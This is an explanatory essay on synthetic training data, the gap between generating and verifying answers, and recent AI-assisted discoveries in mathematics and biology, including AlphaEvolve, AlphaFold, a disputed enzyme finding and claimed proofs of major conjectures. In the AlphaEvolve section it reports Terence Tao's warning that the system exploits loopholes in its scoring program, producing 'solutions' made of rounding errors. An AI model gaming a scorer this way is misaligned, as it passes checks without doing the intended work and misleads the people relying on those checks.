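Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 is easier than factoring 8,633. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that for many problems no method of finding solutions is nearly as fast as checking them. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap, and it lets a model learn from its own output. If a model solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts, a developer can collect 10,000 attempts, keep the hundred or so that pass a check, and train the next model on those.

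The gain from filtering has an exact size. Suppose a generator produces output $y$ with probability $p(y)$, and a fraction $q$ of its output passes. The distribution of what remains then differs from the generator's by

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid \text{pass})\,\|\,p\big)=\log_2\frac1q$$

bits. With one success in 100, that is 6.6 bits for every solution kept. The generator could produce these solutions but could not tell which ones they were.

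The source of those bits depends on the verifier. A proof checker's verdict is already implied by its fixed rules and the proof, so it only saves the learner computation. A laboratory test adds information about the world that was in neither the model nor its training text. Data filtered by such a test depends on the world through the test as well as through the text, so the data processing inequality no longer limits it to what the text contained.

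Imperfect checks can still work, but their value depends on how often the generator is right. This table gives the share of correct answers among those a checker accepts:

| Checker | If 1% of answers are right | If 50% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts 90% of right answers, 5% of wrong ones | 15% | 95% |
| Accepts 90% of both | 1% | 50% |

A good checker is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where wrong answers are so common that the few per cent it mistakenly accepts outnumber the right ones.

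A model that judges its own answers may fit any of these rows. If it made a calculation error, it may catch the error on a second pass, and training on the corrected answers would help. If it has learned something false, it will probably accept answers that rest on it, as in the last row. It may even rate those answers above others, so that each round of training makes them more common. An outside check protects against this, but R-Zero's models learned only from their own majority vote.

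### AlphaGeometry's hundred million theorems

The clearest success of synthetic data is AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and which needed no human solutions. Its successor solved the geometry problem in that year's Mathematical Olympiad. To create the data, one program drew random diagrams of points, lines and circles. A second program, a deduction engine, derived every fact it could from each diagram, then traced each fact back to the parts of the diagram it depended on. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs.

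If a triangle $ABC$ has $AB=AC$ and $D is the midpoint of $BC$, the engine can derive that the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal, because the line $AD$ splits the triangle into two identical halves. But the theorem mentions only the triangle, so someone who wants to prove it this way has to think of adding $D$. When the engine works forwards, $D$ is already in the figure. The developers removed such points from the problem statements and trained a language model to put them back. The proofs of about nine million of the theorems included a step of this kind.

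To solve a new problem, the engine derives what it can. If it gets stuck, the language model suggests an extra point or line and the engine tries again. The system solved 25 of 30 problems from past Olympiads, while the best earlier program had solved 10. The engine solved only 14 on its own, so the language model had learned to suggest useful points and lines from data that contained no human proofs.

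AlphaGeometry closely fits the advice of Finzi and colleagues, because its training data took little computation to generate and was hard to work out in reverse. The data also posed no risk of model collapse, since the engine derives each theorem by valid rules instead of imitating earlier output. People still supplied those rules and the vocabulary for describing diagrams, and they translated the Olympiad problems into that vocabulary. Random theorems are also mostly uninteresting. The system learned to solve problems that people had found worth posing, and that ability is easier to measure than the ability to pose them.

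### Use in large models

General language models have no deduction engine for most of what they write about. For pretraining, Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can make up for a shortage of real data. Mixing the two can speed up training, sometimes five- to tenfold, but the resulting model is no better than one trained on real data. Models trained on synthetic data alone have done well when they were small or had a narrow purpose, such as classifying text or writing code.

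The evidence is better for post-training, where synthetic examples have improved reasoning and the handling of long documents. This fits the theory, since post-training often involves tasks whose answers can be checked, and it fits OpenAI's use of generated examples for reasoning and coding. But outsiders can't tell how far synthetic data has already replaced human text in the leading models, because the companies don't disclose how much of their training data is synthetic.

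### The "big world" objection

Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake" in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He was interviewed alongside Khurram Javed, a former student with whom he founded the company Oak Lab. Their reason is the *big world hypothesis*, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. Sutton's examples of this complexity include the wear in a robot's motors and what his interviewers were thinking at that moment. He and Javed argue that a program that generates data is small, so a model that learns from it learns about a small and inaccurate world.

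Javed added that someone has to decide which synthetic data is worth having. He imagined a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Engineers would have to understand echolocation before they could produce the right training data, so the drone could not learn anything they had not already worked out. One interviewer suggested that the model's loss could show which data helps. Javed asked in reply who would generate the data if all the engineers went on vacation.

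The objection is strong for the drone but weak for geometry. A few rules define everything that is true in Euclidean plane geometry, so a small program can generate error-free data about it. AlphaGeometry's developers needed a way to generate problems along with their answers, but they did not need to know how to solve an Olympiad problem. Javed's question about the engineers applies to how companies work now. Systems such as Absolute Zero already invent and select their own puzzles, although people built the programs that check them.

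The interviewer also raised self-driving cars, several of which learned mostly in simulation before they went on the road. Javed answered that engineers must have revised those simulators repeatedly as they found differences from real traffic, and Sutton said that something unexpected would still happen when the car drove. Both points seem right, but a simulator that needs correction can still be useful, because a car can practise many near-collisions in it that would be unsafe to practise on a street.

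Javed accepts simulators if the agent builds its own from experience and corrects it when it is wrong. A drone that learned a model of its echoes and practised in that model would be learning from synthetic data, and its real flights would serve as the verifier. Practice could let the drone learn far more from each flight, but it would still have to fly in a new room to find out how that room sounds.

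## Discovery where answers cannot be checked cheaply

The methods described so far work best when a verifier is fast and exact. A search that needs a million attempts would take one computer about twelve days if each check took a second, but it would take one technician about 19,000 years if each check took a week of laboratory work. Laboratories run many tests at once, but rarely a million, so a search that depends on slow checks has to start from much better guesses. Checks can also be noisy, and for some questions experts don't agree on what would count as a right answer.

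### Programs that can be run and scored

Google DeepMind's FunSearch shows how much a language model can discover when its answers can be checked quickly. Romera-Paredes and colleagues described it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). One of their problems generalises the card game Set. The game has 81 cards with four features each, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A collection that contains no set can have at most 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest collection without a set found before FunSearch had 496.

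The researchers wrote a routine that goes through the cards in order of priority and takes each one unless it would complete a set. The language model wrote only the short function that assigns the priorities. FunSearch showed the model two earlier versions of this function, the worse one first, and had it write another. It then ran the new version and counted the cards collected. It discarded versions that crashed and was more likely to include high-scoring ones in later prompts. Several populations of programs evolved separately, and FunSearch periodically cleared the worst half of the populations and restarted them with the best programs from the others. After around a million attempts, it had a function that collects 512 cards.

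The language model's weights never changed during this search. The model supplied Sutton's variation, the scoring program evaluated the results, and the stored programs provided the retention.

AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch that Novikov and colleagues presented in 2025, rewrites whole programs of hundreds of lines and uses stronger models. FunSearch needed checks that took at most 20 minutes on one processor, but AlphaEvolve can use checks that take hours on many processors because it needs thousands of attempts instead of millions. Better guesses can therefore make up, at least partly, for checks that take more computation.

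On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about three-quarters of the time and improved on it in about a fifth of cases. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. Its most famous result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice to 4-by-4 matrices takes $7\times7=49$ multiplications.

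Some of these records need qualifying. Abraham Waksman had published a method with 46 multiplications in 1970, but it works only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Strassen's method is valuable because it can be applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix, which Waksman's restriction rules out. Within weeks of the announcement, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic gave a version with 48 multiplications that needs no complex numbers. On a problem about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 1.1446 to 1.1584, and Robert Gerbicz raised it to 1.1731 later the same month. In the last two cases, the program had found something new, but people who studied the problem soon improved on its result.

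The mathematician Terence Tao, who tested AlphaEvolve with colleagues on 67 problems, warned that it is very good at finding loopholes in the scoring program. If the scorer tolerates small rounding errors, the search may find a "solution" that consists of rounding errors. People therefore still had to write a scorer that rewarded what they intended, which requires knowing in advance what a better answer would look like.

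### AlphaFold and fifty years of measurements

A model can still learn from the results of a slow check if people have already done that check many times. Measuring one protein structure could take months or years, but biologists have been depositing these structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. AlphaFold 2, which transformed the field in 2020, trained on about 170,000 of them. The CNN report *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, published by Scripps News, attributes AlphaFold's strength to this narrow, specialised data collected over decades.

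AlphaFold learned from data on proteins rather than from articles about them. It receives a protein's amino acid sequence along with related sequences from other species. If two positions in the sequence tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change at one would spoil the fit without a matching change at the other. These patterns come from evolution, and the model can use them even if no biologist understands them. AlphaFold also trained on its own confident predictions for several hundred thousand further sequences, so part of its training data was synthetic.

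Outsiders checked AlphaFold's predictions in a competition held every two years. The organisers hand out protein sequences whose structures experimenters have measured but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about the width of an atom.

AlphaFold's success is hard to repeat in other fields because few have an archive like the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold is also less reliable for proteins on which the archive has little data, such as those with no fixed shape.

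### Hypotheses that a laboratory has to test

A design for a new protein is harder to check than a prediction of an existing protein's shape, because someone has to make the new protein. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* (2026) reports that two of the company's models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets. Overall, more than 20% of the designs attached. If each design had a 20% chance of success, a laboratory that tested ten, which it could afford to do, would have an 89% chance of at least one success. But the success rate ranged from 90% on some targets to 0% on others, where more attempts of the same kind might never have helped.

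People gave the models little guidance beyond the first prompt. Most of the targets are standard, and other designers have published results on them. This allows a fair comparison, but it also means the models could draw on prior work. A protein that attaches to its target would still need much more development to become a medicine.

An easier test is to ask for a hypothesis that somebody has already confirmed but not published. In 2025 Google gave its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and criticise ideas, a question from José Penadés's laboratory at Imperial College London about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. His team had spent years finding out that they do so by using tails from different viruses. The system ranked this explanation first within two days. *New Scientist* later reported that the system had access to an earlier paper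 by the team that contained a key part of the answer. Penadés said all the pieces had been published, but separately. On his account, the system's achievement was to combine published findings that already implied the answer.

### The enzyme system credited to Claude

In September 2026, a similar question about prior work became a public dispute. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presented the first results from the company's new biology laboratory. Anthropic said Claude had reached them "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system, recognisable by repeated stretches of DNA, that scientists adapted to edit genes.

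*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* describes how Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had Claude agents search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The scientists supplied five example enzymes, and the agents wrote their own search software. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, collected more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases and picked out some 3,500 candidate systems, which they narrowed to about twenty.

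An agent found a repeated sequence of about 200 letters in the DNA next to one of these genes. The gene belonged to a jumbo phage, an unusually large virus that infects bacteria, and had a partner gene of unknown function nearby. Yoon and colleagues named the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. They argue that a conventional program would have missed the repeats because it looks only for features specified in advance.

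The laboratory evidence so far is limited. As Perfil reports, the team found in data from a 2022 experiment that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules during infection. The team then put the repeats into *E. coli* and saw small RNAs there too. Nobody has shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs or what the system does for the virus. The enzyme was already known. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described one such enzyme and the non-coding stretch beside it. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this earlier work and claims to have discovered only the repeats and their link to the enzyme.

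Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had worked at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. According to Zimmer's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, Mestre came across the enzymes, which his Copenhagen group nicknamed "jumbotrons", in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He says they had identified both the repeats and the partner protein more than a year before the announcement, partly from the same 2022 data that Anthropic's agents used. They had published none of this, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript with Claude, which he used throughout his research.

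The *New York Times* reviewed messages and figures that document the work, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that many people in the field knew about the systems. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not trained on user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre does not claim proof that his material reached the model. He told CNN he thinks the search more plausibly involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. In the same report, the molecular biologist Ilya Finkelstein noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

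If Mestre's account is right, people already knew about ART but had not published it, so it is a poor example of AI discovering something humans did not know. It could still be good evidence about the method. If no information leaked, Claude found a pattern in raw DNA that experts also considered worth years of study, and that agreement makes the pattern more likely to be real. The patent filing is another possible source of a leak, since applications usually become public after 18 months, but it may not have described the repeats.

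Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude noticed the pattern by reading the DNA sequence. The session transcripts show it examining the sequence directly, and the researchers traced the behaviour to signals inside the model Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This makes recall less likely, but doesn't explain why the agent looked there or judged the repeats important. Zimmer notes that the scientists did not publish their exact prompts. Anthropic could test the ability, without any dispute over who found the pattern first, by planting artificial repeats beside other genes and seeing whether new agents report them.

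### Questions with no agreed check

Laboratory experiments can eventually establish what ART does, but not whether it was the best thing to look for. The value of a research question may become clear only decades later, and it depends partly on what people do with the answer. Theories can be just as hard to judge. Copernicus's system predicted the planets' positions hardly better than Ptolemy's, so a verifier that scored predictions would have given the two similar scores. Those who preferred Copernicus's system thought it explained more with fewer arbitrary assumptions, but others disagreed.

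Scientists mostly rely on expert judgement for such questions, which is noisy. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers of research proposals also failed to foresee which ideas would work.

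Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to get a better judgement by asking people who had spent months on the same question. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the use of the model and additional money for computing. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data differs from what it was built for. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version:

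| Criterion | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Most colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the original authors, and originality scored at least as high as any other criterion.

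Both agents lacked judgement about what to do next. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to show whether the ideas would work. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed itself after five. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals, seen them fail and concluded that no such signal exists. Lack of time or money does not explain this well, since each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent.

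The agents could also consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms the human experts later made. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. For now, the study is good evidence that an AI can be competent at research engineering and still have poor research judgement.

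### Outcomes that can be known only by running the process

Some answers are hard to reach even when the rules are fully known and every step can be checked. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than carrying out its steps. He argues that this irreducibility permanently limits what AI can do in science.

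Cellular automata, the rows of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, make the idea concrete. Under rule 90, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. The resulting pattern looks intricate, but there is a shortcut. If $c_i(t)$ is the state of cell $i$ at step $t$, and $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two", then for any whole number $k$

$$c_i(t+2^k)=c_{i-2^k}(t)\oplus c_{i+2^k}(t)$$

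To find a cell's state 1,024 steps ahead, it is enough to look at the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right. Rule 30 is only slightly different:

$$c_i(t+1)=c_{i-1}(t)\oplus\big(c_i(t)\text{ or }c_{i+1}(t)\big)$$

Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for it, and Wolfram believes there is none.

Wolfram argues that a system in nature carries out a computation, and so does anyone who predicts it. According to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, nearly all systems that aren't obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computations, so a predictor can't in general expect to work out what a system will do before the system does it. Science remains possible because irreducible processes, which have no general shortcut, contain what Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility, or aspects that do have shortcuts. For example, a physicist can't follow every molecule in a gas but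 can calculate the gas's pressure. Wolfram thinks AI could help find more of these pockets.

Wolfram also trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. It continued the simple parts of the pattern correctly but got the details of the complicated parts wrong. The result illustrates the argument but adds little support, since a larger network might find regularities that this one missed.

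The Principle of Computational Equivalence is a conjecture, and it is seldom possible to prove that a given process has no shortcut. But if Wolfram is right, the limit applies equally to people, who also have to compute to predict, so it gives no reason to think that AI must stop at what people know. A machine can run an irreducible process as well as anyone, and a faster machine will predict further ahead. The argument does rule out a system so intelligent that it never needs to simulate or experiment.

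### Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over

Developers can train a model on mathematics and programming and hope that it also becomes better at choosing problems and judging theories. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), by Huan and colleagues, compared more than 20 open models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. When the researchers trained one model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning also improved it in other subjects, while imitating worked solutions often damaged its general abilities.

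That is a hopeful result for reinforcement learning, but the other subjects were also tested with questions that could be scored. Measuring progress on tasks whose answers are hard to check means waiting for experiments or paying experts for days of work, so there are few such measurements. Kirgis and colleagues made one of the more careful ones and found little sign of transfer to research judgement. They couldn't rule it out, because they had no version of Opus 4.8 from before reinforcement learning to compare.

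A developer could try to address this problem by training on the verdicts of an AI reviewer, which would make research judgement a task that is easy to check. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this, since their AI reviewers mostly rejected papers that deserved rejection. But a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well on these two papers. A test of whether an AI reviewer can recognise good research would have to include good papers as well as bad ones, and experts would first have to agree on which were which.

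## What AI systems have discovered in mathematics

Mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for an experiment. In 2026, AI systems settled several questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, and there were claims that they had settled many more. They should not be able to do this if they can only return what people already know. The amount of work people contributed varied widely between results, so each has to be examined separately.

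### Unit distances in the plane

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős found that you can get more pairs by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance, which occurs in more directions, becomes 1. On a grid with spacing 1, a step of length $\sqrt{65}$ can go 1 across and 8 up, or 4 across and 7 up, since $1^2+8^2=4^2+7^2=65$. Swapping the across and up distances and reversing directions gives 16 such steps from each point, compared with four steps of length 1. Dividing every coordinate by $\sqrt{65}$ gives a large grid about $8n$ pairs.

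The best choice of length gives $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $c$ is a constant. The term $c/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number.

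OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. The company gave it a collection of Erdős's problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which it disproved. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. These nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a shorter, more general version.

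The idea is easiest to see with the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i^2=-1$. Each one is a point on a square grid. Some ordinary primes split into two factors among them, such as $5=(2+i)(2-i)$ and $13=(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Taking one factor from each pair gives

$$(2+i)(3+2i)=4+7i \qquad\text{or}\qquad (2+i)(3-2i)=8-i$$

which are two of the steps of length $\sqrt{65}$. Each further prime that splits doubles the number of steps, but it also makes them longer, so they need a larger grid. This cost is why Erdős's gain fades as $n$ grows.

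The new construction keeps the prime fixed and changes the number system. It uses number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions with the roots of equations. In the fields used here, each number corresponds to a point in each of $f$ planes. A single prime, such as 101, can split into $f$ pairs of factors, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with $f$. A number at distance 1 from the origin in one plane is also at distance 1 in all the others. The proof collects numbers that lie within a fixed distance of the origin in every plane, then keeps only their positions in one plane.

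Suppose this gives $n$ points, with $n$ at most $A^f$, and each point is at distance 1 from at least $B^f$ others on average. If $B$ is greater than 1, then

$$B^f \;\ge\; n^{\delta},\qquad \delta=\frac{\log B}{\log A}$$

and $\delta$ does not shrink as $f$ grows. The hard part is keeping $B$ above 1, because the numbers in larger systems usually become sparse fast enough to cancel the gain. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved that there are infinite towers of number fields in which this sparseness stays under control. Later mathematicians showed how to make chosen primes split all the way up such a tower.

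People soon improved the result. The worked example in the simplified proof has a $\delta$ of about $6\times10^{-38}$. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised it to 0.014 the same month, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites a later figure of about 0.0316. The best upper limit, from 1984, allows a $\delta$ of up to one third.

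### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns functions made of polynomials. For example, the function that sends $(x,y)$ to $(x+y^2,\,y)$ can be undone by another polynomial function, which sends $(u,v)$ to $(u-v^2,\,v)$. The Jacobian determinant of a function, calculated from its derivatives, measures how much the function stretches space near each point. Here it is

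$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2y\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}=1$$

at every point. The conjecture states that whenever this determinant is a constant other than zero, another polynomial function can undo the original.

In July 2026 a counterexample to this conjecture appeared, credited to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Such a counterexample is unusually easy to check. Anyone with algebra software can calculate the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which means the function has no inverse. The check doesn't depend on how the counterexample was found or on trusting whoever found it.

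The conjecture was also notorious for attempted proofs that contained errors. A model that rated the plausibility of mathematical claims by how often people had argued for them would have rated this one highly.

### What a Lean check establishes

Most proofs take much more work to check than a counterexample of this kind. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that allows a computer to check them. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

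People used to write Lean code by hand, which was slow. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, wrote in September that AI can now generate it, and that Anthropic's complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had drawn little attention. Mathematicians have also begun to use Lean as a timestamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people can follow.

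Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, posted four questions in November to ask about any Lean proof that an AI has generated. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

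Software can help with the last three questions, for example by listing the axioms a proof relies on, which would expose a "proof" that simply assumes the result. The first question needs someone who understands the mathematics. If a formal definition accidentally has contradictory requirements, no object satisfies it, and almost anything can be validly proved about the objects it defines. Similarly, it is true that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes.

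A successful check of a formal proof shows that the formal statement is true, provided the axioms and the checking software are sound. It does not show why the statement is true, whether the method is new, or whether a written proof that comes with the code contains the same argument as the code.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, which is one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. If a flow does not stay smooth, some quantity such as the fluid's speed becomes infinite after a finite time, which is called blowup. An example of blowup would count as a solution even if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

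In September 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working in a personal capacity, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published proofs of blowup with an outside force for several related equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The strategy came from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup*, Alpöge and Buckmaster worked through many rounds with language models to get the details right.

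On the same day, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem itself, in the version with an outside force, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The claim came with a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in October that the two proofs do not correspond. If they are right, the Lean proof may still establish the theorem, but it gives no reason to trust the written proof that people would read to understand the theorem.

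On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced that they could prove a stronger result, without the outside force. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, described their proof for the Euler equations as readable and the one for Navier–Stokes as readable but incomplete. The stronger Navier–Stokes result was therefore still unconfirmed at that point.

### OpenAI's October release

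In October OpenAI released a large collection of results from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Reports differ on the number. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts. The newsletter Understanding AI gives 706 "significant results", *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* (Bumiller) gives over 350 findings, and Quanta Magazine gives 377 results.

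The two lower figures agree, and the two higher ones roughly agree. Most likely, OpenAI published about 380 results in a little over 700 manuscripts, or nearly two per result. The figure of 706 would then also be a count of manuscripts, perhaps from a slightly different version of the collection.

Quanta reports that most of the results came from a single prompt, so people contributed little beyond choosing the problems. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that those without one could contain errors. In mid-November Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the stricter Lean tests on many of them. The release is good evidence that a model can produce a lot of research mathematics, but it was still unknown how many of the results were correct and worthwhile.

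### The Riemann Hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer further along the number line. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only 7.8% of those up to a million. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,630 primes below a million, while the true number is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the errors in such estimates to the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s}=\prod_{p\text{ prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

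These formulas work when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other complex numbers. The Riemann Hypothesis is the conjecture that, apart from the negative even integers, every $s$ with $\zeta(s)=0$ has real part $\tfrac12$. If this is true, the error in the estimated number of primes below $x$ does not grow much faster than $\sqrt{x}$.

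On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. It also covers the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about a larger family of functions. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he began serious work on 6 October, made the main breakthrough on 15 November and reached the generalized version a day later.

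Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about polynomials over finite number systems. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a helper polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, so if each solution counts as a zero $m$ times, there are at most $D/m$ solutions. Mathematicians call $m$ the multiplicity and detect it by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivative, so the method does not carry over directly.

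Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length a note by Alpöge, who says that the approach combined two ideas from a simplified setting and that he guided the work to the right analogous situation. The substitute for multiplicity was a long chain of theta lifts, which are known ways to turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested the chain's length, $\sqrt{X}$ steps for a sum over numbers up to $X$. Alpöge credits Claude with tens of equally striking contributions and writes that it "far outpaced" him near the end.

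This account comes from an Anthropic employee describing an Anthropic product. He admits that he has not mastered the parts Claude worked out, and he wrote in a footnote that his description of them "might make zero sense". He released the proof itself as 17,374,215 lines of Lean, so its correctness does not depend on his description.

The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities ran several independent checkers. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled all 175,187 files and found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

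There was less reason than usual to doubt that the formal statement correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis, because people had written it before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how the statement became part of Mathlib. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves the same statement. Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo later repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

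In *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, Singal (2026) describes a widely shared claim that the proof has a fatal flaw, but reports that the experts thought the proof had held up. Anyone making this claim would have to show either that every checker was wrong or that Mathlib's statement does not express the Riemann Hypothesis.

By early December the proof was much shorter. Alpöge conceded that his code was full of garbage, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports versions with 300,000 and 76,000 lines. At least 98% of the original was therefore unnecessary. Defector adds that some mathematicians were starting to understand the argument. The Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, which requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. The institute's president said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according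 to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A person may also have been close to a proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written over almost twelve years without AI. Masullo said it was not ready to share. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that his former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, called the draft credible and without major gaps. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. If Masullo can repair them, there will be two proofs by quite different routes.

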